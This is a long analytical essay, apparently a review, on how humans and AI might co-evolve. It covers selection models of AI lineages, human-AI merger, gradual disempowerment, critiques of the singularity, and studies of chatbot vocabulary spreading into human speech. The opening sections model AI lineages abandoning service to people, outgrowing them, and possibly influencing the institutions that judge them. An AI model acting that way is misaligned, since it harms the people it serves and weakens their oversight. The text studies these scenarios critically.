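Lo and Zhao describe two ways for a lineage to cross that line. One is through investment. Each unit of resources invested in service brings in $rh_H/k$ units of restoration. Once a unit invested in the lineage's own backup systems brings in more than that, selection switches abruptly from service to backups, and the lineage keeps investing in restoration but no longer gets it from people.

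The other way needs no new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount in total, each instance gets less as the AI population grows, so $h_H$ falls and the ratio rises. As long as the lineage can keep growing without human help, population growth alone eventually ends service.

The lineage has more reason to serve when failures are more frequent, so making AI more reliable weakens that incentive. A safer power grid or a better-tested AI system is good for customers, but in this model it also leaves the lineage with less to insure against.

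### Who takes the trouble to check?

Accurate targeting takes work, because people have to find out which systems helped them before deciding which to restore. Lo and Zhao therefore let people differ too, with some making the effort to check and the rest restoring systems at random.

If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, those who check it bear a burden that the others avoid. In the model, the checkers leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and the service that their checking sustained then disappears too. Economists call such a benefit a public good. The usual example is a lighthouse, which guides all ships, including those whose owners did not pay for it.

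Checking can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already do it. Otherwise AI provides too little service to be worth the effort of checking. In the numerical example above, about 71 per cent of people would have to check before selection favoured any service, even if checkers never made a mistake.

This part of the model seems the least realistic. People don't inherit a fixed tendency to evaluate software, and they have ways of paying for public goods that don't depend on who has more children. Shipowners pay harbour dues, and taxpayers fund food inspectors. A single well-funded inspectorate could check AI systems for everyone. The underlying problem is still real, because each firm and government would like someone else to pay for the checks.

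### Some service may not be enough

Selection might favour some service to people without favouring enough. Lo and Zhao assume that instances which serve people raise human population growth by an amount $\beta_+$ and that the others lower it by $\beta_-$, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If nothing limits that influence, people survive in the long run only when

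$$f^* > \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

This applies when AI can outgrow the human population without human help. If an AI instance that serves people does as much good as one that doesn't serve them does harm, at least half of the instances must serve people to prevent human decline. In the numerical case, at most 20 per cent do, so each one would have to do more than four times as much good as each of the others does harm. People could therefore decline even while some machines still did useful work for them.

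The paper tests how often selection favours enough service by drawing 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges the authors chose, assuming that lineages depend entirely on people for restoration. Selection favours some service in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough in only 2.4 per cent. Using more generous ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share together raises the second figure to 99.7 per cent. The authors warn against reading these figures as probabilities, and the large change in the results supports their warning.

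Butler's argument is strongest where AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all. If people decline, they can restore fewer instances, so each failure reduces the AI population more and the pressure on people eases. In one simulation, people decline, AI collapses, people recover, and AI then starts to grow again. Complete dependence therefore keeps machines from driving people to extinction, but it doesn't make them kind to people.

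When lineages can restore themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. More people can offer more restoration, which encourages service and helps the population grow, but the same feedback speeds up the decline when the population shrinks. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. In 52 per cent of them, service reached the required level within ten human generations. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI down and gave the human population time to grow, while a single failure in another run did not.

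### What the model assumes

The bleakest results leave out payment in normal times. If people give the instances that serve them a reward worth a share $B$ of their normal output, selection favours full service whenever $rB \geq k$. In the numerical case, perfectly targeted rewards worth 10 per cent would be enough, even without failures. Customers already do something similar, since firms run more copies of the systems that people pay for. In the random draws, a reward of 20 per cent raises the share of combinations with enough service from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. But payment may reward the wrong things, because customers also pay for products that waste time or harm other people.

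The model assumes that instances of a lineage fail together but act separately. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can no longer insure itself by having only a few instances serve, and selection usually favours either full service or none. In the numerical case with perfect targeting, full service then survives only if the lineage can restore less than 0.6 per cent of what people can. Large groups of agents that coordinate their work may be closer to this version.

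In three simulated cases with fifty AI generations to each human one, the typical mix of lineages took 12 to 45 human generations, or between three centuries and more than a thousand years, to get close to the level that selection favoured. That leaves people plenty of time to change the rules. It is also hard to reconcile with Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines would redesign themselves long before selection had finished sorting them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that judge them.

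Nobody has tested the central mechanism. Both the harm from systems that do not serve people and its effect on the size of the human population are assumptions. There is no record of failures that would wipe out every instance people did not restore, so $p$ is a guess. AI firms also decide which models to train and retire, and they may restore a profitable model whether or not it has served the public. The paper presents the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model's most useful result is that machines' dependence on people protects people only if they can tell which machines deserve their help.

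### Becoming one individual

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and machines reproduce separately, so helping the other side always puts the helper at some disadvantage. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) draw on biology to ask whether growing dependence could instead bind the two into one unit that selection acts on as a whole.

Such mergers have happened before. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed many-celled bodies, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* uses the complex cell as its main model. That cell arose from two microbes that once lived independently, one of which became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria cannot live alone,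 and they reach the next generation only if the cell does, so the partners largely share the same fate.

That would remove the problem Lo and Zhao describe. A machine that could reproduce only as part of a human-machine unit would gain nothing by neglecting its human half. But forming such a unit would mean losing independence. A release on idw, a German science news service, notes that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms. The parts weren't necessarily better off, and people might end up as dependent on the larger unit as mitochondria are on the cell.

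The evidence so far mostly shows dependence. heise online's *Research*, a news report, says that the authors point to AI's influence on how people choose partners. This could affect human evolution by changing who has children with whom. But children don't inherit the dating app through which their parents met, and the company that runs it can replace its software independently of the couple.

Paul Rainey has since set a stricter test. Human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation in ways that let selection act on the combination, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* For example, families could hand down an AI that shaped how their children developed, and some of these combinations could leave more descendants than others. Nothing like this exists yet. Lo and Zhao also count 25 to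 120 AI generations for each human one, so most people would change AI partners many times in their lives.

Rainey also argues that a transition need not begin with two separate organisms. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that a lineage may itself produce a new component that later becomes part of a larger individual. Biologists could easily dismiss such a component as a tool or by-product. This answers the objection that people made AI and so cannot merge with it as one microbe merged with another, but it doesn't make the merger more likely.

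Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on the conditions for evolution among AI systems and on whether humans and AI might be entering a major transition. Eörs Szathmáry helped to found the theory of such transitions in the 1990s, so biologists are at least taking the idea seriously. Evolution among AI systems would not be enough to show that such a transition is happening, because they might evolve as competitors, parasites or useful livestock without ever becoming part of us.

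### Losing influence by degrees

Unlike Good's explosion and Rainey and Hochberg's merger, a third account involves no dramatic change. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people rely more and more on AI and slowly lose influence over their own societies, even if no machine seizes power. A firm might let software write its reports, then choose its suppliers, then set its strategy, and each step could save money. Eventually the directors may be unable to make different decisions, even though they still sign them.

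This resembles the reverse of Butler's conjecture. Governments and firms have reasons to look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did that work, those reasons would weaken, even if the same people and laws stayed in place.

An appendix by Lo and Zhao shows how individually sensible choices could lead in this direction. People can rely on AI completely or keep up the skills to manage without it. Keeping up those skills puts them at a disadvantage until the AI fails. Selection keeps a share of people independent equal to the probability of a failure in a human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage, up to a limit of one.

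Suppose, as in the paper's example, that independence from AI puts people at a 30 per cent disadvantage and that AI goes through fifty generations for every human generation. If AI fails in 1 per cent of its generations, everyone stays independent. If it fails in 0.2 per cent, 32 per cent of people stay independent, and at 0.02 per cent only about 3 per cent do. At least 40 per cent must stay independent for people to keep enough control over AI that it benefits from serving them. They lose that control because AI works well, without anyone deciding to give it up.

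People could lose influence by delegating tasks to AI systems, even if the systems reliably did what people asked. A serious objection is that people could then ask the systems to protect human influence, just as a client who hires a lawyer usually gains influence because the lawyer acts on the client's instructions. But this assumes that clients can recognise bad advice and that their wishes don't conflict. If a million firms had AI systems that followed their instructions, competition between the firms could still produce an economy that none of their owners would have chosen.

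People also have influence that does not come from being useful. Pensioners vote and shareholders collect dividends without working. But both depend on courts and officials continuing to enforce their rights, and there is little experience of societies that need hardly anyone's labour.

Because the loss is gradual, people can notice it and act. Lo and Zhao suggest institutions that preserve more independence than individuals would choose. For instance, a hospital could require its doctors to make some diagnoses unaided, and a ministry could keep staff who can check its software. These measures would be tempting to cut, since they cost money every year but show their value only when something goes wrong.

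## The case that no singularity will come

Many critics think machines would not find enough large improvements to sustain Good's intelligence explosion. Others doubt that intelligence is the kind of thing that can explode, or see the singularity as a religious hope expressed in technical language. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened some of these objections but had little effect on others.

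### Gains that cost more each time

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines might come close to human intelligence, but disputed the growth that is supposed to follow. At a steady 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so most supporters of the hypothesis expect much faster growth. Thorstad argued that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

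Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at the pace known as Moore's law, doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Firms kept up the pace only by putting far more money and people into research. Machines might do research faster than people, but they would be drawing on the same dwindling supply of discoveries.

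Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical defence of the intelligence explosion, describes what diminishing returns could look like. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the one after that gains 2.5 per cent, and so on. Then

$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

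No machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process, however many generations follow. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, intelligence would increase a hundredfold within 49 generations.

Returns might diminish more gently than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the "recalcitrance", which is the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes. Suppose a machine's design effort is proportional to its ability $M$, which starts at 1 and at first rises by 0.3 a year. If $R$ is the recalcitrance relative to its starting value, then

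$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{0.3M}{R}$$

| How recalcitrance changes | First doubling | Second | Third | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as ability rises ($R = 1/M$) | 1.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Stays the same ($R = 1$) | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Rises slowly ($R = \sqrt{M}$) | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5.5 years | About 200 years |
| Rises in step with ability ($R = M$) | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 13.3 years | About 3,300 years |

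Machines improve machines in all four rows, and each gain increases the effort that goes into the next. Yet in the last two rows, every doubling takes longer than the one before.

Bostrom assumed the first row when he asked readers to suppose that AI's capacity had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad replied that the effort behind Moore's law had risen enormously and that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

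Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought the returns might even grow. He argued that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answered that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still many easy discoveries to make. It is also far from obvious that Turing's advantage was small.

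Chalmers has better defences of the thesis than the example of Turing. The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and a hundred generations might be enough. Speed might also keep rising after intelligence stops rising. If machines design the chips they run on, and double their speed with every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings well short of infinity. But researchers only 21 per cent more intelligent than human ones and a thousand times faster could still do a thousand years of thinking in a year.

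Recent progress has weakened one of Thorstad's arguments. He pointed out that exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and he invited opponents to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which METR, an organisation that tests them, has found doubles every few months. The gains in chess also looked linear partly because they were measured in Elo ratings. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds.

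The fishing argument still stands, though. AI firms have been spending much more each year on computing and research, so their systems could be improving quickly even while each improvement costs more than the last, as happened with chips. To refute the fishing argument, someone would have to show that the gain from a fixed amount of effort isn't shrinking.

### Where the curve bends

Fast growth often slows down. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth like this follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then flattens. The simplest S-curve is

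$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM\left(1 - \frac{M}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the initial growth rate and $K$ is the ceiling. When $M$ is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, it still grows 99 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling at all. Someone observing the early part of the curve therefore can't tell whether the ceiling is a hundred times higher or a million times higher.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend, as Kurzweil's do, but it doesn't show whether machines will level off below human ability or far above it. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just brought people to the upper limit of intelligence, and the skills machines have gained since then make it even more surprising.

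Thorstad gives reasons to expect growth to slow at some point. A program that can speed up only nine-tenths of its work can never run more than ten times as fast, and the same kind of limit applied to Licklider's 15 per cent. Chips overheat when engineers pack in more transistors, which are already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Better AI may find ways round some of these limits, but so far it has mostly increased the demand for chips and electricity.

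### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

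Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. Kling quotes them in *The Complexity Brake* as saying that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job.

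Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Neural networks have since shown that understanding wasn't necessary, although their developers didn't need to scan brains either. Recent progress has weakened the complexity brake argument more than any other sceptical argument, but the brake may still slow brain science, and with it the implants that Kurzweil is counting on.

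The writer Ramez Naam put a similar idea into numbers, in a passage that Gwern quotes. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

That figure doesn't fit his starting point. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, then under a square law a designer with an intelligence of $x$ can build one of $2\sqrt{x}$. The AI could build a successor of about 2.8, which could build one of 3.4, then 3.7, towards a limit of 4. Naam was right that this isn't runaway growth, but the machines would still approach four times the intelligence of a team of experts, which most people would consider a dramatic change.

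### No ladder of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He expected engineers to create many strange new kinds of mind, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

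If he is right, it makes little sense to say that people and machines have reached the same level overall. For example, people might score 20 for memory and 80 for judgement, while a machine scores 90 and 50.

| Weight given to judgement | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 70 |
| 70% | 62 | 62 |
| 90% | 74 | 54 |

Whether the machine is ahead, level or behind depends on how much judgement counts. Human-machine parity is therefore clearly defined only for a given measure, and a common level for humanity has to be a set of separate floors, such as one for reading and another for reasoning. But the objection that there are many kinds of intelligence holds only while people remain better at some that matter. If the machine scored 90 for both, it would be ahead whatever the weights.

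Kelly argued that a tool built to do everything does nothing very well, and that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His point about physical tasks still holds, but general-purpose chatbots now write, translate and program, often better than the specialised software that came before them. He also found no evidence that AI's performance was doubling at regular intervals. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computing. METR's results count against Kelly on this point, though they cover a limited range of tasks and are weak evidence about intelligence in general.

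Chalmers had already offered a way to make the argument without a general notion of intelligence. He assumed that any increase in some ability $G$, such as programming, brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more $G$, and that people can build a system with more $G$ than they have. Under these assumptions, $G$ will explode unless something intervenes. So will any other ability $H$, provided that large enough gains in $G$ always raise $H$.

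Chalmers considered that last condition more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he left open which abilities would rise together. An explosion in programming ability might therefore transform some parts of life and leave others much as they were.

Kelly's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined, is against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back. Cells take days or years to respond to a treatment, however clever the biologist is, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need to build a particle collider. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, so someone has to check it against the real thing.

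He overstated his case, since scientists do sometimes discover new things in old data. But the gains of 2025 and 2026 in mathematics and programming don't shorten clinical trials. His argument is weaker against machines that improve machines, because most experiments in AI research run on computers. AI research could accelerate for some time while medicine moved at closer to its old pace.

### A companion in place of an upgrade

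Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems in Barcelona, argued in *Rise of the humanbot* (2017) that evolutionary and structural constraints might rule out most of what people expect from the singularity, including immortality, implants that expand the mind, and intelligent machines. Genetic variants that affect several traits at once, which are a problem for Hsu's plan to enhance people, seem to be one such constraint.

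Solé expected people and robots to form what he calls "humanbots" first. In his scenario, a robot that can talk and learn lives with one person for years. It remembers events they have shared, adapts to the person's habits and draws on earlier conversations when it answers. The person begins to rely on it to remember names, places and plans. Solé describes the brain and the robot's artificial network as two parts of one larger network, joined by these shared memories. As the connections multiply, the boundary between the two partners becomes harder to identify.

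Solé sorted relationships between people and robots by the mental complexity of each partner and by the emotional engagement between them. A robot vacuum cleaner scores low on engagement. Paro, a robotic seal that responds to cuddling and seeks eye contact, scores high despite its modest abilities, and it has reduced anxiety in patients with dementia. Some owners of AIBO, a robot dog, held funerals for their pets when they could no longer get them repaired. Solé thought a humanbot would be most likely to form where a person's memory was failing and a capable robot took over part of its work.

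A funeral for a robot dog shows that its owner was attached to it, but not that the two had become one. For that, the robot would also have to be shaped by its owner and lose something if it were given to someone else. AIBO met this condition to a small degree, because owners could encourage or discourage its behaviour by tapping its head. The funerals also show that the arrangement is fragile. If the manufacturer stopped repairing the robot, a person who had kept half a lifetime of memories in it would lose far more than AIBO's owners did.

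Machines can now hold a conversation, which weakens his doubts about machine intelligence but also brings the humanbot closer, since he assumed that the robot would need no real intelligence. His doubts about immortality and implants stand, because a better chatbot does not change how the body ages or how the brain takes in information. A humanbot could still help someone with dementia a great deal, but preserving human ability is very different from creating a superhuman mind.

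### Growing alike without merging

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) allows that a technological singularity may be coming but denies that it would be unique. In his view, the formation of stars, the origin of life and the first multicellular organisms were also singularities, and there will be more.

He compares such different things by how much energy flows through each kilogram of them per second. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, comes to about 6 watts per kilogram, and a laptop to about 28, which is similar to a human brain. Modern society comes to about 50 watts per kilogram of human body weight, over ten times the figure for hunter-gatherers. Airliners reach about 1,000 watts per kilogram. The figures for both people and machines have been rising, much faster for machines, although those for engines and aircraft already seem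 to be levelling off in an S-curve.

Chaisson concludes that people may become more like machines while machines become more like people, "neither merging nor dominating, as much as coexisting". He compares this co-evolution to that of plants and animals, which adapted to each other's benefit and still live side by side.

Chaisson's measure is a weak foundation for this. Kelly complained that nobody could say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and energy flow does rank the Boeing higher. But an electric kettle that weighs a kilogram and uses 3,000 watts scores about a hundred times as high as a laptop. Chaisson's warning that he is measuring complexity and not intelligence doesn't resolve this, because a kettle isn't complex.

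The historical comparison also offers limited reassurance. Plants and animals as groups have coexisted for hundreds of millions of years, but most of their species have died out, and Chaisson himself writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers. Recent AI progress cannot settle whether humans and machines will coexist, since more capable machines could either live alongside people or dominate them.

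### A faith in endless growth

In his 2017 essay *Resisting Reduction*, Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, compared belief in the singularity to a religion. He objected to treating the world as a problem that enough computing power can solve. The science writer Adam Becker made a similar criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which describes a faith in endless growth and in escape from every human limit, including death.

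Kurzweil's life gives the charge some support. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in future technology to his father's death from a heart attack at fifty-seven. Kurzweil described a person as a very profound software program with no backup, and he became certain that his father would soon return.

Growth that never ends would also run into physical limits. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By Chaisson's figures, civilisation uses about 19 terawatts. If that rose by 2 per cent a year, it would double every 35 years, and after eight doublings it would equal about 4 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. This would warm the surface by about 3°C, even without any greenhouse gases. Solar power collected on the ground would avoid this extra warming, because that sunlight heats the Earth anyway, but its supply is also finite.

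But the eight doublings would take 280 years, and a singularity wouldn't need that long. In the earlier table, machines became a thousand times more capable in 23 years when recalcitrance was constant. A limit on growth over centuries is a good argument against endless growth, but it doesn't rule out a short explosion.

A prediction isn't false just because people wish for it. Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, openly combines technology with religion, but his reply to Allen was an ordinary technical argument and turned out to be partly right. Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he was more cautious than a believer discussing salvation would be, writing in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He also thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build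 more intelligent successors.

It is fairer to call belief in the singularity a faith when no observation could prove the believer wrong, as with Altman's gradual singularity. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 can at least be checked. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made it harder to dismiss the expectation of very capable machines as faith, but it is not evidence that anyone will bring back the dead.

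### Would a merge end the human species?

The philosopher Émile Torres worries that a successful singularity could be a form of human extinction. If people replaced their bodies and brains with machines, *Homo sapiens* would disappear, even if its successors remembered being human. Torres accuses some enthusiasts of welcoming this outcome.

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, reply that people matter more than the species they belong to. An implant that improves someone's memory does not kill them, and a series of such changes need not either. Chalmers argues that enhanced people, or close simulations of human brains, would probably keep the basic values of the humans they came from. Those values are imperfect, but in ways we understand. He adds that enhanced people would still count as human, at least in the near term.

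But he also suspects that a biological core would limit how fast an enhanced brain could think. Enhancement would then be only a first stage, after which people would either give up the biological core or fall behind machines built without one. He concedes a good deal to Torres here, since people who merge with machines may be unable to keep up without losing most of what makes them human.

The transhumanist answer works best for someone who freely chooses each change. It works less well if people can't earn a living without the changes, because they may then accept an implant for the same reason people now accept a job they dislike. The species would end only if everyone merged or the rest left no descendants, so its future depends largely on whether those who refuse can still live well. More capable machines could make refusing harder, but they don't settle whether a merge would count as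 survival.

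## Do human and machine language converge?

Most sceptics and enthusiasts accept that people and machines already influence each other. Language is a good place to check this because we have records of the words that both people and language models use. If each side adapts to the other, the records should show linguistic convergence, a growing likeness between human and machine language. This could happen because machines learn to write as people do, because people pick up machines' habits, or both.

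### Who adapted to whom

The first programmers of electronic computers did all the adapting to the machine by writing in machine code, in which numbers stand for small operations such as fetching a value or adding it to another. From the 1950s, programs called compilers took over part of this work by translating more readable instructions into machine code. In COBOL, a business language from 1960, a programmer could write ADD BONUS TO SALARY. This looked like English, but the computer accepted only a fixed set of sentence patterns, and a misplaced full stop could change what the program did.

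Licklider had expected people to write more legibly for a computer that could read handwriting. The Palm Pilot, a handheld computer from 1996, required them to learn a new alphabet called Graffiti, which reduced each letter to a simple stroke, so that an A became an upside-down V. Apple's earlier Newton was designed to read ordinary handwriting but often misread it, and Palm's designers found it easier to have people change how they wrote.

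Early search engines matched words and made little use of grammar, so people learned to type "cheap flights Rome" instead of a full question. Many people speak more slowly, loudly and clearly to a voice assistant than to a friend, much as they might to someone who is hard of hearing.

Deacon's point about brains and languages would suggest that software should adapt to people, since software can change faster. But for decades people adapted to machines because it was easier. Nobody knew how to write software that could handle ordinary language, while a person could learn Graffiti in an afternoon. Language models have made it much easier for machines to adapt, and people can now write prompts in plain English.

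Before chatbots, people learned special ways to address computers, but their ordinary language stayed mostly the same. People who wrote Graffiti on a Palm Pilot still crossed their As on paper, and hardly anyone talks to friends in search keywords. Chatbots would be different if people picked up words from them and used those words with each other.

### How a model comes to sound like people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human text. They then train it on examples of helpful answers and finally on human feedback. Juzek (2026) notes in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that this last stage rewards more than correctness. Raters may also favour answers that sound helpful, safe or sophisticated, which encourages a recognisable style with many hedges, a positive tone and frequent use of certain words.

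The style can differ greatly from ordinary writing. Juzek gave an OpenAI model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists' originals. In English, the model used the verb "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, and the journalists in 16.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) point out in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* that it is hard to call this a simple error. If the raters liked such words, the model did learn human preferences, but it learned the raters' preferences rather than its users'. A model therefore moves towards the language of the people who wrote its training text and the people who rate it. Its users may talk quite differently from both groups.

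### Prompts that change with the machine

Users still have to adapt to machines that accept plain English. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people had to reproduce a picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. A computer scored how closely each result resembled the target, and DALL-E 3 users scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average.

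To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The change of model alone improved the pictures and accounted for 51 per cent of the total gain. The other 49 per cent came from the new prompts people wrote in response to what DALL-E 3 could do, although the statistical evidence for this part is weaker. The new prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which could not make use of their extra detail.

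DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so they described more. This is the reverse of what happened with search keywords, because a better machine led people to write more like they would for a human illustrator.

For a third group, GPT-4 secretly rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This removed 58 per cent of the newer model's advantage, because the rewriting often added details or changed the meaning. A machine that adapts on a person's behalf can make the results worse if it misjudges what the person wants.

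Jahani and colleagues explain the choice of effort with a simple formula. The quality of a result is $Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$, where $\theta$ is the capability of the machine, $s$ the skill of the user and $x$ the effort that goes into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs the user $k$, the best choice gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\frac{\theta s}{k}, \qquad Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

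They write that effort rises as machines improve. In these equations, it rises only until quality reaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent of perfect, and then falls. For a fully skilled user with $k = 0.1$, the best effort is 3.5 when capability is 0.2, peaks at about 3.7 and falls to 2.3 when capability is 1. The experiment covers one change of model, so it cannot show whether users have since passed such a peak. But the formula is a reason to expect that people will eventually have to do less of the adapting.

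### Words that spread from chatbots

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses podcasts to study whether chatbots affect how people talk to each other. A writer can paste in a chatbot's sentence, but people in an unscripted conversation have to choose their own words. The latest version of the study covers podcasts up to April 2026. The researchers started with 1.4 million episodes and kept the 824,634 that passed their tests for spontaneous conversation.

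They identified ChatGPT's favourite words by asking OpenAI's models to polish older human texts and counting which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out, they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms because someone who says "delve" may be saying it in place of "explore".

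| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after the release, compared with the estimate | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, where speakers probably have less contact with AI-edited prose, use of "delve" fell by 7 per cent in the first period. The pattern is consistent with AI influence, though the rise in the general sample was weak.

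A rise in one word could be a coincidence, so Yakura and colleagues also examined the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most. Compared with their controls, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). The average rise disappeared when they repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one, which makes it unlikely that the rise simply continued a trend already under way before ChatGPT's release.

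The later fall in the use of "delve" has at least two possible causes. People had begun to mock the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's models were using it less. GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing about 380-fold when it edited scientific abstracts, while GPT-5 made the word slightly rarer than in the originals. Podcasters and the chatbot both used the word more, then less, within a few years. Other favourites, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have kept their gains.

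Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine things, such as a mug, the researchers randomly decided which of two synonyms the chatbot would use. After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

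This experiment is the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people say, because of its random assignment. It is weaker evidence of how long the change lasts, since the test came minutes later. People borrow words from human partners to a similar degree, but no human talks individually with hundreds of millions of people, as a chatbot does.

Anderson and colleagues got a similar result from a smaller sample of 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, so that a change in the mix of podcasts could not explain the result. Words that earlier studies had linked to AI became about 23 per cent more frequent on average, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent. But of the 20 AI-linked words that occurred at all, only 14 rose. Six fell, including "crucial" and "realm",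 which fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise.

### What happened to writing

Written language has changed more, but it is harder to tell who changed it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that Kobak and colleagues found a sharp rise in the use of hundreds of style words across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. It also describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports, which changed in vocabulary and formality and became more positive after ChatGPT came out. When the researchers had GPT rewrite older reports, several of the same changes appeared, which links them to AI more directly than timing alone could. Neither study can show whether an author learned a word from a chatbot or let the chatbot write the sentence.

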